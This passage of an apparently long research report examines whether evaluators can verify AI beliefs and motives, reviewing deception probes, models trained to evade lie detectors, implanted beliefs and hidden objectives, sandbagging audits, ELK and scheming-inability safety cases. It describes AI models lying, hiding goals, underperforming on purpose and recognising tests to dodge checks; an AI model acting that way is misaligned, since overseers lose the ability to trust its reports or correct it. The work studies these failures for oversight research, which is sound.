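A better way of hiding the negation might fix this. Herrmann and Levinstein's deeper objection is that consistency can't single out truth. A model trained on internet text probably represents what scientists, conspiracy theorists and most other people think, and many of those sets of opinions are roughly consistent too. A probe that found one of them instead of the model's own beliefs would still have a low loss.

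### Probes for deception

Researchers can also train a probe to recognise deception without first working out what the model believes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on pairs of examples in which instructions told the model either to be honest or to deceive. They used the instructions as labels, so they assumed that a model told to deceive was deceiving.

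They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging only 1% of ordinary ones. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work for *Did you lie?*, its researchers found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging an answer. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

The share of flagged answers that are actually deceptive also depends on how common deception is. Suppose a model gives a million answers and one in a thousand is deceptive. At the corrected rate, the probe flags 732 deceptive answers and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 7% of the flagged answers are deceptive. If one answer in ten is deceptive, about 89% of the flagged answers are. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how likely the model is to deceive before interpreting the probe, just as they do before interpreting the model's own reports.

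*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tested two kinds of detector on a wider range of lies, some prompted and some produced by training. In many settings, both did little better than guessing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reuses some of the data and explains that a reply was labelled a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. This is the method of asking twice, so a model whose belief changed in between would count as lying.

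The Institute's researchers compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned in training. For prompted lies, they again used the model's answer to a neutral question as evidence of its belief. For trained lies, they used reasoning in which the model wrote down the belief it later denied. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it correctly identifies. Guessing scores 0.5.

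| Detector | What it examines | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did-You-Lie" probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fall to 0.52 makes the first probe look worse than it is. It still gave a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer about 75% of the time, so part of the fall came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only the lies that were visible in that reasoning, which gave the language model an advantage.

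*Did you lie?* points out that the selection was hard to avoid, because establishing that a test model is lying is already a form of lie detection. Its test models can therefore contain only lies that some existing method can detect. The paper concludes that detectors may help as one auditing tool among several, but can't yet support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence.

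Probes also appear to confuse a false statement with the circumstances in which a model makes it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from a model playing the same character. A probe that can tell true from false only when the instructions differ may be responding to the instructions.

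### Training against a lie detector

All these probes were applied to models that had not been trained against them. Developers will be tempted to use a lie detector during training to make models more honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied the effects of doing so in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions. Each example has one truthful reply and one that contradicts the instructions. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and according to the instructions, an app showed unsuitable content to children. The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples, then set a reward of 1 for the truth, 2 for a lie that the probe did not detect and −1 for a lie that it detected. The extra reward for an undetected lie stood in for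 human raters who prefer a pleasant falsehood.

Suppose the probe catches a fraction *d* of lies, whatever their wording. A lie then earns 2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d* on average, which is more than a truthful answer earns only if *d* is below 1/3. Yet some of the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers, even though the probe caught about 70% of the lies in the original examples. They had learned to produce the kinds of lies that it missed.

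This depended on the training method. GRPO has the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones, so the model can discover what gets past the probe. DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, which allows much less exploration.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught in the original examples | Lies in the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
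| DPO | 82% | 15% |

A third factor was how far training allowed the model to move away from its starting point. GRPO maximises

*R* − *β* × *D*,

where *R* is the reward, *D* measures how much the model's behaviour differs from that of the original, fairly honest model, and *β* sets the penalty for differing. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised *β*. At low values, around 90% of the answers were lies that the probe missed. With a probe that caught about 90%, *β* mattered much less. They recommend accurate detectors, limited exploration and a strong penalty, along with a separate monitor that developers keep out of training.

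The word "evasion" should be read cautiously here, for two reasons. The experiment counted a reply as a lie if GPT-4o judged that it contradicted the instructions, which doesn't establish what the trained models believed. The reported probe scores also came from the original model's activations, not the trained model's. The trained models had learned to write lies that looked honest to a probe on the original model, but this doesn't show that they could hide a belief in their own activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing that. It reports training a model to defeat a method that reads knowledge from a model's internals, and recommends using the method only alongside other checks.

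So an evaluator can't rule out that a model's motives influence what a probe reads from its activations. But developers know, without asking the model, whether they have trained it against a particular probe. A probe that played no part in training therefore deserves more trust, although a capable model might still evade it.

### Conditions for a belief

A number that a probe can read from a model may not be something the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

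The first is accuracy. The representation should mostly be right about matters where we expect the model to have true beliefs, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs so well. The second is coherence. If the representation marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same truth value. Azaria and Mitchell's method relied only on accuracy, and Burns and colleagues' method relied only on coherence. The trouble with negation suggests that neither is enough on its own.

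Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities can reveal what the model believes about job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that activations sometimes encode truth differently even for closely related statements, such as positive and negative statements about cities. More sophisticated methods might still find a pattern that covers both.

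The last condition, use, is that the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. Accurate and coherent information is not enough for belief, since a library catalogue can contain it without believing anything.

To judge whether a model is using a representation as a belief, an observer again needs some idea of the model's motives. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs but use them very differently.

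In one of their examples, a person who doesn't want to get wet asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it recommends the newspaper. This would be good evidence that the model had been using the belief, but that conclusion depends on the model wanting to keep the person dry. A model that wanted the person soaked would recommend the apple at first, and after the same edit it might recommend the umbrella. An observer who assumed the model was trying to help would conclude that the edit had made it more confident that umbrellas keep people dry.

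### Editing the belief

Even so, experiments like this are interpretability's best response to the circularity. When researchers change a representation and the model's answer changes, they learn something without believing anything the model says. They measure the answer only as an effect of the change, so it does not have to be honest.

In an early test, Marks and Tegmark looked for directions in a model's activations that seemed to encode truth. They asked the model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and compared its answers before and after they reversed the encoding. If the answers get systematically worse, the model is probably using those directions to answer.

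One such test can't show whether the researchers changed a belief or a motive. Suppose the code reviewer is the deceptive AI that calls the code safe while believing it is flawed. Suppose also that it can choose whether to run the code on files it needs.

| What the edit changes | What the AI says | Does it run the code on its own files? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Safe" | No |
| Its belief, from "flawed" to "safe" | "Safe" | Yes |
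| Its motive, from deceptive to honest | "Flawed" | No |

An evaluator who looked only at what the AI says would mistake the edit to its motive for a change of belief, because that edit changes the answer. The edit to its belief would seem to do nothing, because this AI says "safe" whatever it believes. The evaluator can tell the two edits apart by looking at the AI's decision about the files, but only if the AI would rather not run flawed code on files it needs. That is still an assumption about what the AI wants, but it is much safer than assuming that the AI is honest.

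Editing could also make tests of motives more reliable. If a researcher could find and remove a scheming model's representation of being watched, she wouldn't have to persuade it that nobody was watching.

### Reading unspoken words

The most detailed work along these lines is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They looked for concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Anthropic's companion article, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares these concepts to thoughts a person can describe, such as a plan for a shopping trip, rather than to the processing that adjusts posture.

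Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, at the current word and at later ones. For a layer with activations *h*, they compute

*J* = the average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

over many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying the current activations by *J* and applying the model's usual last step produces a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model say at some point. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out what a pattern of activations generally leads to, and not just what happened in one conversation.

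When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list of words decoded from its internal activations. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in what it wrote.

They then asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the list pointed to soccer. They replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby one, changed nothing else, and the model said "Rugby". They repeated this across 14 categories, such as countries and animals. The substituted answer was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

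To test whether these patterns were special, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full representation of each concept in two. The part that matched the lens accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance. Exchanging that part moved the replacement into the top five in 59% of trials, while exchanging the rest did so in only 5%. When they also stopped the larger part from affecting the lens patterns further on, its effect fell to zero.

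These causal results are impressive, but the experiments measured the word the model went on to say. They show which activations control a report, and a choice of sport isn't a belief about the world. If a model had a belief it was never disposed to put into words, the lens might not detect it.

Other findings suggest that the same patterns affect more than what a model says. When they were suppressed, a model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list, and removing the corresponding patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This resembles the experiment of removing a model's belief that it is being tested. But removing the pattern for "fake" may also change other things, such as how seriously the model takes any moral problem in the scene.

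The lens also produces individual words rather than whole thoughts. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick", which the researchers could check against the behaviour they had trained. In an unfamiliar model, the word "trick" alone wouldn't show whether the model plans to trick the user, which is a motive, or suspects the user of tricking it, which is a belief.

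Descriptions in whole sentences might settle such questions, and some researchers have trained language models to describe another model's activations this way. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) call these models activation oracles. Training one requires activations whose content researchers already know, so the question about labels that applies to probes applies here too. An oracle's descriptions are also statements by a language model, which someone has to check. A 2026 post by Rajamanoharan, Nanda and a colleague is titled *Current activation oracles are hard to use*.

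### Lies with nothing in common

Even if researchers had reliable labels and could edit any representation they found, they might fail to build a general deception detector, because a model's lies may have no common internal cause. Smith and colleagues compare the problem with interrogating people. To the extent that interrogation works, it does so because lying tends to make people stressed, and an interrogator can notice or exploit the stress. Nobody knows whether language models have anything similar.

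Written plans can serve as a partial substitute while models still need them, but a detector for unwritten deception has to find something else that cases of deception have in common. Detection would be easiest if a single pattern of activations always appeared when a model deceives. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception, such as a learned reflex to say something false, to work through separate mechanisms with no universal pattern.

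A more sophisticated behaviour could also lack an internal representation. A chess program, for example, may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can notice this habit and prepare for it. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because it finds each one afresh by searching for good moves. Smith and colleagues don't think today's language models work quite like this, but they suggest that a model that reasoned internally, without words, might.

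This difficulty is less serious for probes that look for beliefs. If a model represented truth in one consistent way, researchers could compare that representation with each statement and find the lies, even if every lie had a different cause. But the evidence that models represent truth so consistently is mixed, and this method would miss any deception that used only true statements. Researchers who found that a statement contradicted a belief also still wouldn't know why the model made it, since the model might only be playing a role.

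If a model's deception were like the chess program's attacks, the best way to predict it might be to work out what the model is trying to achieve and what it believes its situation is, as an opponent does with the chess program.

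## Can independent ground truth break the circle?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so someone must already know what the model believed when it produced them. Those labels might come from ground truth, which is a correct answer known from a source independent of the system being checked. It could be a fact about the world, or a belief or motive that researchers have trained into a model.

### Error or lie

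Suppose evaluators have already thoroughly tested 2,000 pieces of code. They ask an AI whether each one is safe. For a randomly chosen half, they also tell it that the company will lose a large contract if the release is late. The AI answers wrongly in 5% of cases without this incentive and 30% of cases with it.

Because the incentive was assigned to cases at random, it explains the extra 25 percentage points. The evaluators can conclude this without knowing anything about the AI's beliefs or motives. But they can't tell whether the incentive changed what the AI said or what it believed.

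| What the incentive did | Wrong answers with the incentive | Honest mistakes among all answers | Lies among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed only the AI's statements | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Changed only the AI's beliefs | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Changed both | 30% | 15% | 15% |

An incentive can change a belief in ordinary ways. The AI might take the planned release as a sign that other people had already checked the code, or search less carefully for flaws. It would then sincerely believe that flawed code was safe.

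Individual answers are even harder to classify. If the incentive never turned a wrong answer into a right one, about 50 of the 300 wrong answers given with the incentive would have been wrong anyway. Each wrong answer therefore has roughly a five in six chance of being due to the incentive, but the results don't show which ones are.

Smith and colleagues give two examples of false statements that may not be lies. A model whose training data ends before an event may be sincerely wrong about it. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever a trigger phrase appears may know that its answers are false, or may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

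The evaluators could check whether the AI relies on the flawed code itself, but this test again assumes something about what it wants.

### Implanting a belief

If researchers can't find out what a model believes, perhaps they can give it a belief they have chosen. The main technique is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model further on documents that other models have written about a world where some false claim is true.

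Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such beliefs take hold. To teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where bakers do this. A language model proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. The researchers added a tag to the start of each document, mixed 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mix using next-word prediction, as in its original training. Without the tag and the web pages, the model kept bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

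Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd. They compared it with telling the model the claim in its instructions and with directly editing the parts of the model associated with a fact. They judged the depth of a belief in three ways.

One test was of generality, meaning whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it. The researchers asked the model for smart-oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Instructions and synthetic documents both did well on this test, while direct editing usually failed.

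The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text containing the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Beliefs implanted through synthetic documents mostly survived these challenges, and some models tried to convert their opponent. Models that had only read the claim in their instructions often abandoned it. The researchers also had a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) before answering, and it did not consistently give up its implanted beliefs.

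The third measure was internal representation. A truth probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then tried a harder test, implanting 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They trained probes to separate true claims from false ones across 59 subjects and tested the probes on the one subject left out.

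| Plausibility of the claim | Example | Could the probes tell it from a true one? |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the training data ends | Indonesia dropped its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | No, for every such claim |
| A possible but false earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | No, for 3 of 5 |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Yes |
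| An obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Yes |

The success with later events is less impressive than it looks, because the original model often preferred the false version before any training. It did so because the researchers had picked surprising real events, and in the false version those events hadn't happened.

A probe that can pick out an implanted claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. They found that one such probe responded partly to how "normal" a text was. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting that style.

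### Who checks the implant?

The measures sometimes disagree. Claims given only in the instructions passed the ordinary truth probe, but models abandoned them in debate. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether these models believed the claims depends on which test one trusts.

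Slocum and colleagues take the collapse in debate as a sign that the instructions never changed the underlying belief. They may be right, but the opponent in these debates was arguing for the truth, and a person who gives up a false belief after hearing good arguments against it may have held it sincerely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to be more inclined to believe facts stated in the prompt. Their beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but gave way under pressure more easily than those from synthetic documents.

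The robustness tests also depend on motive. A model told to say what it "actually" believes has to be willing to do so, and a model that had only learned to defend the claim would pass. Slocum and colleagues looked at internal representations partly because training might teach a model to act as if a statement were true without believing it.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that implanted beliefs would provide reliable labels, but concluded that they don't avoid the problem. Researchers know which documents they trained the model on, but to find out whether the model believed those documents, they have to use the same tests they would use on any other model.

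This can seriously distort an evaluation. Suppose implanting a false claim works in 70 out of 100 models, but researchers label all 100 as believing it. A perfect belief probe would score 70%, while one that only detected exposure to the documents would score 100%, so the researchers would choose the wrong probe.

Researchers could discard the models that fail other tests of belief, but they would then be left with only beliefs that those tests can already detect. An implanted belief is hardest to verify when researchers have also trained the model to hide it, which is the case that matters most for detecting lies. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to believe the user was a particular gender and not to say so, but the belief still influenced the models' replies.

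Implanting still has an advantage over ordinary observation because the researchers know what they changed. If a model recommends 450°F only after training on the documents, they know that the training caused the recommendation. If several quite different tests give consistent results, a changed belief is the most likely explanation.

### Implanting a motive

Researchers have also trained models to have hidden goals and asked other people to find those goals. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) set up an auditing game of this kind, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what its creators had trained it to do.

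The hidden objective concerned reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) explains how the training worked and repeats most of it on Llama 3.3 70B. The model first learned from synthetic documents that reward models have about 50 strange biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that put chocolate in recipes, use unnecessary decimal places or recommend films. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. The last stage taught it not to admit what it was doing.

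The documents therefore implanted beliefs about what reward models like, and the later training was meant to add a motive to please them. To test for that motive, the researchers left five biases out of the later training. The model had read about these five but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It exploited them anyway, which is hard to explain if it had only learned a separate habit for each rewarded bias.

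This is a good test because the researchers had some control over the beliefs, but it doesn't completely establish the motive. A model might add decimal places because the documents led it to expect that AI systems like itself do so, without caring about its score. The test also showed that the same intention can produce different models, so knowing what the trainers intended isn't enough to know what motive they produced. When the replication used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy high-scoring answers, the tendency did not extend to the untrained biases. It did when the training compared high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones.

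Teams in the original game did find the objective. One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into simpler features that people can try to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams succeeded by looking at which features were active. The autoencoder had also been trained on the synthetic documents, which auditors of an unfamiliar model could not arrange. Tricks with the model's output also helped. When asked to continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, the original model revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples. In the replication, this almost never worked after concealment training.

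### Newer auditing games

The teams in that game knew that there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by including harmless models with distracting habits, such as double negatives. The other models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, so their creators could prove that they had the missing ability. The investigators misclassified most of the models, partly because the harmless ones looked suspicious. However, Taylor and colleagues had directly trained the other models to underperform, and a model trained this way may have no conception of hiding its ability. The password therefore gave ground truth about the models' abilities, but not about why they underperformed.

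Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a better result. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 56 models in *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and was further trained not to confess it. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this rate to 58.0%, while altering the targets' activations to try to make them more honest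 lowered it to 22.3%. The scoring was somewhat generous, because the investigator could submit ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

The difficulty also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents, but the tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations. All the models were playing an invented AI called PRISM-4, which makes it less clear that a "secret loyalty" was the model's motive rather than part of a role.

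To study the effect of the training method more closely, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but interpretability tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers had blended it into a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how an unwanted motive would arise. Quirks that a model had picked up by imitating another model were usually harder still to find.

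A high score in an auditing game may therefore show only that the implanted behaviour was easy to see. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with biases in clinical questions. An auditor without access to the models' internals tended to identify the bias more often in models that mentioned it more often in their written reasoning (the correlation was 0.79). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether tools that help find implanted behaviours help as much with natural ones.

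### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Ground truth is available only for questions that someone can check. The hope is that a model that learns to answer these honestly will also answer honestly when nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it may not.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show if a proposed series of actions is carried out. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with a camera, and the video would look just as good.

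The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. This again infers belief from competence, like recovering a world model from an agent's success at known goals. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They would train it on simple cases where people can see everything that happened.

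Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers from that. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer.

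| What happened | What a person watching would conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night | The diamond is there | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| An obvious theft | The diamond is gone | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A swap for a perfect fake | The diamond is there | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

The training cases include only situations like the first two, so they can't show which reporter the training has produced. Mistakes in the labels would also make training favour the simulator. If people label 10,000 videos and get 1% wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a direct translator that is always right matches only 9,900.

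Neither reporter needs to want to deceive anyone. They differ in what they are disposed to say, which is a difference in motive as this report uses the term. That difference becomes visible only where human judgement differs from the predictor's knowledge.

Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that translating the predictor's knowledge would be the most natural way to answer, and they don't claim that training will usually produce the simulator instead. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure. A method that fails this very demanding standard might still work on the systems people actually build.

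### Harder cases

An obvious reply is to find situations that would fool an observer but that someone else knows the truth about. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will conclude that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates this observer will give the wrong answer, and training will penalise it.

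But the reporter could instead simulate a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would then pass but still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics so that people could label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training may give the predictor knowledge more efficiently than any research process can explain it to people. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed human and still fail on cases that require knowledge this human lacks. Another proposal is for people to adopt whatever new model of the world predicts best, but such a model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

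Rewarding a particular kind of answer doesn't obviously help. Trainers might reward reporters whose answers vary more, because answers that draw on the predictor's knowledge should vary in ways that the video can't explain. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this by using the predictor's internal state only as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

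Harder cases therefore work only if the AI knows nothing important that the labellers can't learn, or if it is also honest about what they can't learn. The sandbagging experiments give a small reason to doubt the second assumption. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a task restored the full performance of models that were underperforming on it, but training on correct answers to other tasks did not. Their models had been trained to underperform selectively, so a model without that training might behave better.

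### Waiting for the truth

Some questions that nobody can check today will have known answers later. For example, it will become clear whether the code works, and a jeweller will eventually examine the diamond. Evaluators could record the AI's answers now and score them once the correct answers are known.

Whether this discourages lying depends on what the AI expects and wants. Suppose it gains 1 from a lie that nobody discovers and loses 5 from one that somebody does. If it thinks the chance of discovery is *r*, the lie is worth

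(1 − *r*) − 5*r* = 1 − 6*r*,

so lying pays when *r* is below 1/6. An evaluator who planned to check a quarter of the answers would expect honesty, but an AI that thought the real figure was a tenth would lie. An AI that cared only about what happened before the check would lie whatever *r* was.

Checking an AI's old answers against what is now known shows how often it was wrong, even if the checking doesn't deter it from lying. But a false answer may have been an honest mistake rather than a lie. The questions that time has settled may also differ from those that remain open. And some discoveries come too late, such as learning that an AI had been lying about whether people could still switch it off.

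### Checks that look like ordinary use

Evaluators can also mix questions whose answers they know into the AI's normal work. If the AI can't tell which these are, it can't be honest only on those. Suppose it gives no false answers to 100 such questions. If it gave false answers 3% of the time, the chance of this would be only about 5%, so evaluators can conclude, without a theory of the AI's motives, that the true rate is probably lower.

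Checking answers against independent ground truth still requires the assumption that the AI can't tell when it is being checked. Suppose an AI lies in 20% of its ordinary work but recognises 80% of the checks and answers those honestly. Evaluators will see lies in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the checks. Gemini was able to guess that safety researchers had written the MASK prompts, which suggests that this worry is realistic. Evaluators could reduce the problem by taking their checks from real work and verifying the answers afterwards, but this would be very expensive.

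The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach whether or not anyone is testing it, so even perfectly disguising the tests would not expose it. To catch it, evaluators need to know something that the AI thinks they don't know. An operator who secretly tampers with the camera has this advantage only while the AI underestimates what the operator can do, and the evaluators would have to find out whether it does without asking the AI.

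## Can a weaker, trusted model break the circle?

Evaluators who can't check an answer themselves could ask another AI to check it, but then they would have to trust that AI too. One proposal avoids an endless chain of checkers by using a model too limited to deceive strategically. Evaluators could accept its verdict on a stronger model without knowing its motives, because it couldn't plan and sustain a lie.

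### Trust based on inability

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls this claim "scheming inability". A system is unlikely to be able to scheme if it lacks the necessary reasoning or situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. A separate argument, "harm inability", is that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even if it schemes. Harm inability would not be enough for a judge, because a judge that can't do damage itself could still approve a dangerous model.

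A model's record of honest answers can't replace an inability to scheme. A model that has answered every checkable question honestly may be honest, or it may be saving its lies for questions that nobody can check. It can't use that strategy if it can't tell which questions can be checked.

The judge can still be wrong, and it can give false answers out of habit. But evaluators can measure its error rate on questions with known answers and expect about the same rate on other similar questions.

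### How to test for inability

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues published a framework for tracking situational awareness and stealth (the ability to act without overseers noticing). According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), they found no concerning level of either in the leading models of the time, but saw rapid improvement from one generation to the next.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents one for a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. Its premise is that an AI needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness to cause unacceptable harm by scheming, so showing that the agent lacks either one is enough. To count as situationally aware, a model must know facts about language models and their deployment, relate those facts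 to its objectives, and seek information about its own deployment and oversight. One objection to the premise, included in the safety case, is that a misaligned AI without situational awareness could still cause harm.

How much margin for error evaluators gain by requiring two abilities depends on whether the tests' errors are independent. If each test has a 10% chance of missing an ability that the model has, and the errors are independent, the chance that both tests miss is only 1%. But a model that failed on purpose would fail both tests, so evaluators can't multiply the probabilities in the case that worries them most.

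The inability argument also holds only until models gain the relevant abilities, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers are building them. Agents need situational awareness to work on their own, for example, and a chatbot is more useful if it can tell what a user is thinking. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that later training, tools and supporting software can give a model abilities it lacked during testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a capability level for stealth and situational awareness, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* predicts that future versions of its safety case will drop the inability argument.

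This is a serious problem for anyone whose trust in the newest models rests on what those models can't do. It matters less for a model used as a judge, because developers can keep an old, small model unchanged and give it no new tools. However, the models it judges will keep improving.

### Was the model trying?

A failed test shows inability only if the model was trying to pass, which is an assumption about its motive. Suppose a small model has a 5% chance of being able to scheme, and any model with this ability passes the test whenever it tries. If half of such models would fail on purpose, a failed test lowers the probability from 5% to about 2.6%. If all of them would, the probability stays at 5%, which is the highest it can be after a failed test.

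The usual reply is that evaluators can fine-tune the model on the test itself, since they know the right answers to questions about the model's situation and can observe whether a monitor caught it acting stealthily. To hide its ability, the model would have to keep failing while being trained to succeed. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiments partly support this, since such training brought out the hidden ability on the task it covered, though not on others.

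*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from a larger model. Kenton and colleagues instructed the model to give wrong answers to maths problems, then rewarded it for answers that a judge accepted as correct. Early on, it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end, its best accuracy was about the same as without the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because the bad behaviour came from a prompt rather than earlier training.

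Fine-tuning might also teach the model an ability it didn't have, but that error is safe because it would only make evaluators reject a harmless judge. Fine-tuning a small model repeatedly takes little compute, and small models are less likely to understand what the training is for. Evaluators therefore have fairly good grounds for believing that a small model can't scheme. It's much less clear what such a model can find out about a stronger one.

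### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak model can supervise a stronger one by labelling its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found that a large model trained on a small model's answers could outperform the small model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated this on 15 language tasks, using teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and students with 7 to 9 billion. The teachers were better than the students at first only because they had already been trained on each task.

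| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 82.5% |
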